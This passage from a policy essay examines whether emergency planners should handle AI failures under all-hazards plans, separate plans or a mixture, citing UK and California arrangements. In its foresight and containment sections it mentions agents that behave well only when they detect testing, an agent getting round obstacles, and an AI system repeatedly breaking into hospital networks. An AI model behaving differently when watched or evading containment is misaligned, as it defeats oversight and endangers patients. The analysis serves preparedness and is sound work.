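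Britain's response system is also less uniform than the phrase "common consequences" suggests, because it combines common arrangements with special plans where the government thinks the cause matters. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes a central directorate, formed in 2025, that oversees both long-term preparation and crises, malicious or not. A lead department takes charge of each risk. The government has added a separate strategy for biological dangers and a Home Defence Programme for hostilities with other states. An AI failure that affected hospitals, banks and power stations on the same day would test this system, since a different department is responsible for each.

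### The parts of planning, applied to AI

| Part of planning | What carries over to AI | What an adaptive source can break |
|---|---|---|
| Shared consequences | Warning, medical care, manual procedures, backup power | Responders may depend on the affected system, and repairs may not last |
| Risk estimates | Failure records for AI services that merely stop working | New models and new defences make the record out of date |
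| Authority | Unified command between agencies | The developer controls the system and may be under investigation |
| Foresight | Red teams and lists of warning signs | An agent may behave differently in a test |
| Organisation | An emergency agency that can reach local services | Containing the system requires specialists from outside that agency |
| Priorities | Equipment and training that help in any long outage | A danger may become feasible between two reviews |

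The first row applies best to AI emergencies, because a patient on a ventilator needs electricity whatever caused the outage. The weak point is the responders' own equipment. For example, a backup dispatch system adds little protection if it depends on the same AI model as the main one, since both would fail together, like the ten county services.

Researchers at RAND have surveyed AI tools that might help emergency agencies, and a tool that speeds up damage reports could save lives after a hurricane. Agencies can avoid depending entirely on an AI system by keeping at least one way to do each essential task without it, such as radio, printed maps or a list of telephone numbers. An intruder who can send messages in the emergency manager's name creates a different problem, because a working radio does not establish who is speaking. Crews would need to confirm orders in a way the intruder could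 not copy.

Risk estimates carry over to only some AI failures. The UK AI Security Institute puts the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete at 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow about 34-fold over the two years that Britain's register uses for malicious risks. The trend may not continue, but a planner who kept one estimate for the whole period could miss a large change. Incident counts will also be hard to interpret. If California lowers its reporting threshold, the count will rise even if developers' systems are behaving no worse.

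The all-hazards approach to command is harder to apply to AI emergencies. A fire chief can take command at a burning factory without knowing how to run it, but nobody can contain an AI system without help from the developer's engineers, who would have to join the response. Those engineers would also be witnesses, and their employer might be facing a lawsuit. The anthrax investigation had a similar conflict of interest if, as the FBI concluded, one of its scientific advisers was the attacker. Emergency planners could ask developers to agree in advance on which records they will hand over and which independent specialists can check them. Without such an agreement, company lawyers might decide what information responders receive.

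AI gives planners an opportunity for foresight that they never had with al-Qaeda. A developer can run the same agent through thousands of practice tasks and see how it gets round each obstacle. A red team can also start with an impossible task, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, instead of a list of targets. However, the warning from Somani and colleagues about tests applies here too. An agent that behaves well when it can tell it is being tested may not do so elsewhere, so good behaviour in exercises is weak evidence of safety.

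California's arrangement is a reasonable way to organise this work, because its AI reports go to specialists within an agency that already works with counties. The history of FEMA after 2003 suggests that if a state later moved AI preparedness to a new technology department and left only the clean-up to emergency managers, the two groups could lose the habit of working together. Still, Cal OES could not simply ask its flood specialists to contain an AI system.

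Few counties could justify employing their own specialists in AI containment, just as few towns need their own nerve agent detectors. But counties can justify printed procedures, staff who have practised with the computers switched off, and backup communications, since these would also help after a storm or an ordinary software failure. A state or national government would have to pay for the specialists. It should also review the list of dangers when an important new AI model appears, rather than wait for the next scheduled update.

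### One plan, a separate plan or a mixture

The best argument for using the common plan is that responders will often start without knowing the cause, as in the outages of November 2026. A call centre that first had to decide whether it faced an "AI emergency" would lose time. The common plan also works if everyone has guessed wrong about how AI will cause harm.

The main weakness of all-hazards planning is that it starts from the damage rather than the cause. If an AI system keeps finding new ways into hospital networks, better care for patients will not stop it. FEMA accepted the same limit for terrorism, but it could rely on the FBI to go after the attackers. No American agency yet has a comparable power to stop a developer's system, so advocates of all-hazards planning cannot assume that someone else is dealing with the source.

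A separate AI plan could name the specialists, give them access to a developer's records and set out when to disconnect a model. Officials would also be less likely to wait for deaths before acting. But they could use the plan only after recognising that AI was the cause, which took even OpenAI days in July. Such events would be so rare that staff might have little practice beyond exercises. The response would also still need ambulances, shelters and public warnings, so the plan's writers would end up copying much of the common plan or depending on people who had never read the AI plan.

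A mixture of the two models is therefore the most convincing choice. Emergency managers would handle the consequences under their existing plan, while a small specialist team traced and contained the AI system. Each group would have someone in the other's operations centre from the start. Cal OES already has the beginnings of this arrangement, with specialists who can receive reports but cannot yet order a shutdown.

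The serious objection to a mixture is that the two teams will sometimes want opposite things. The specialists may want to disconnect a model immediately to stop it spreading, while a hospital asks for another hour to move patients who depend on it. Clinton's 1995 directive left a similar decision to the attorney general and did not say when to make it. California's proposal partly addresses this by requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure that works, but a hospital and a containment team may disagree about which measure that is. The legislature could name one official to decide and require them to hear from both teams before signing the order, unless the delay would put lives at risk.
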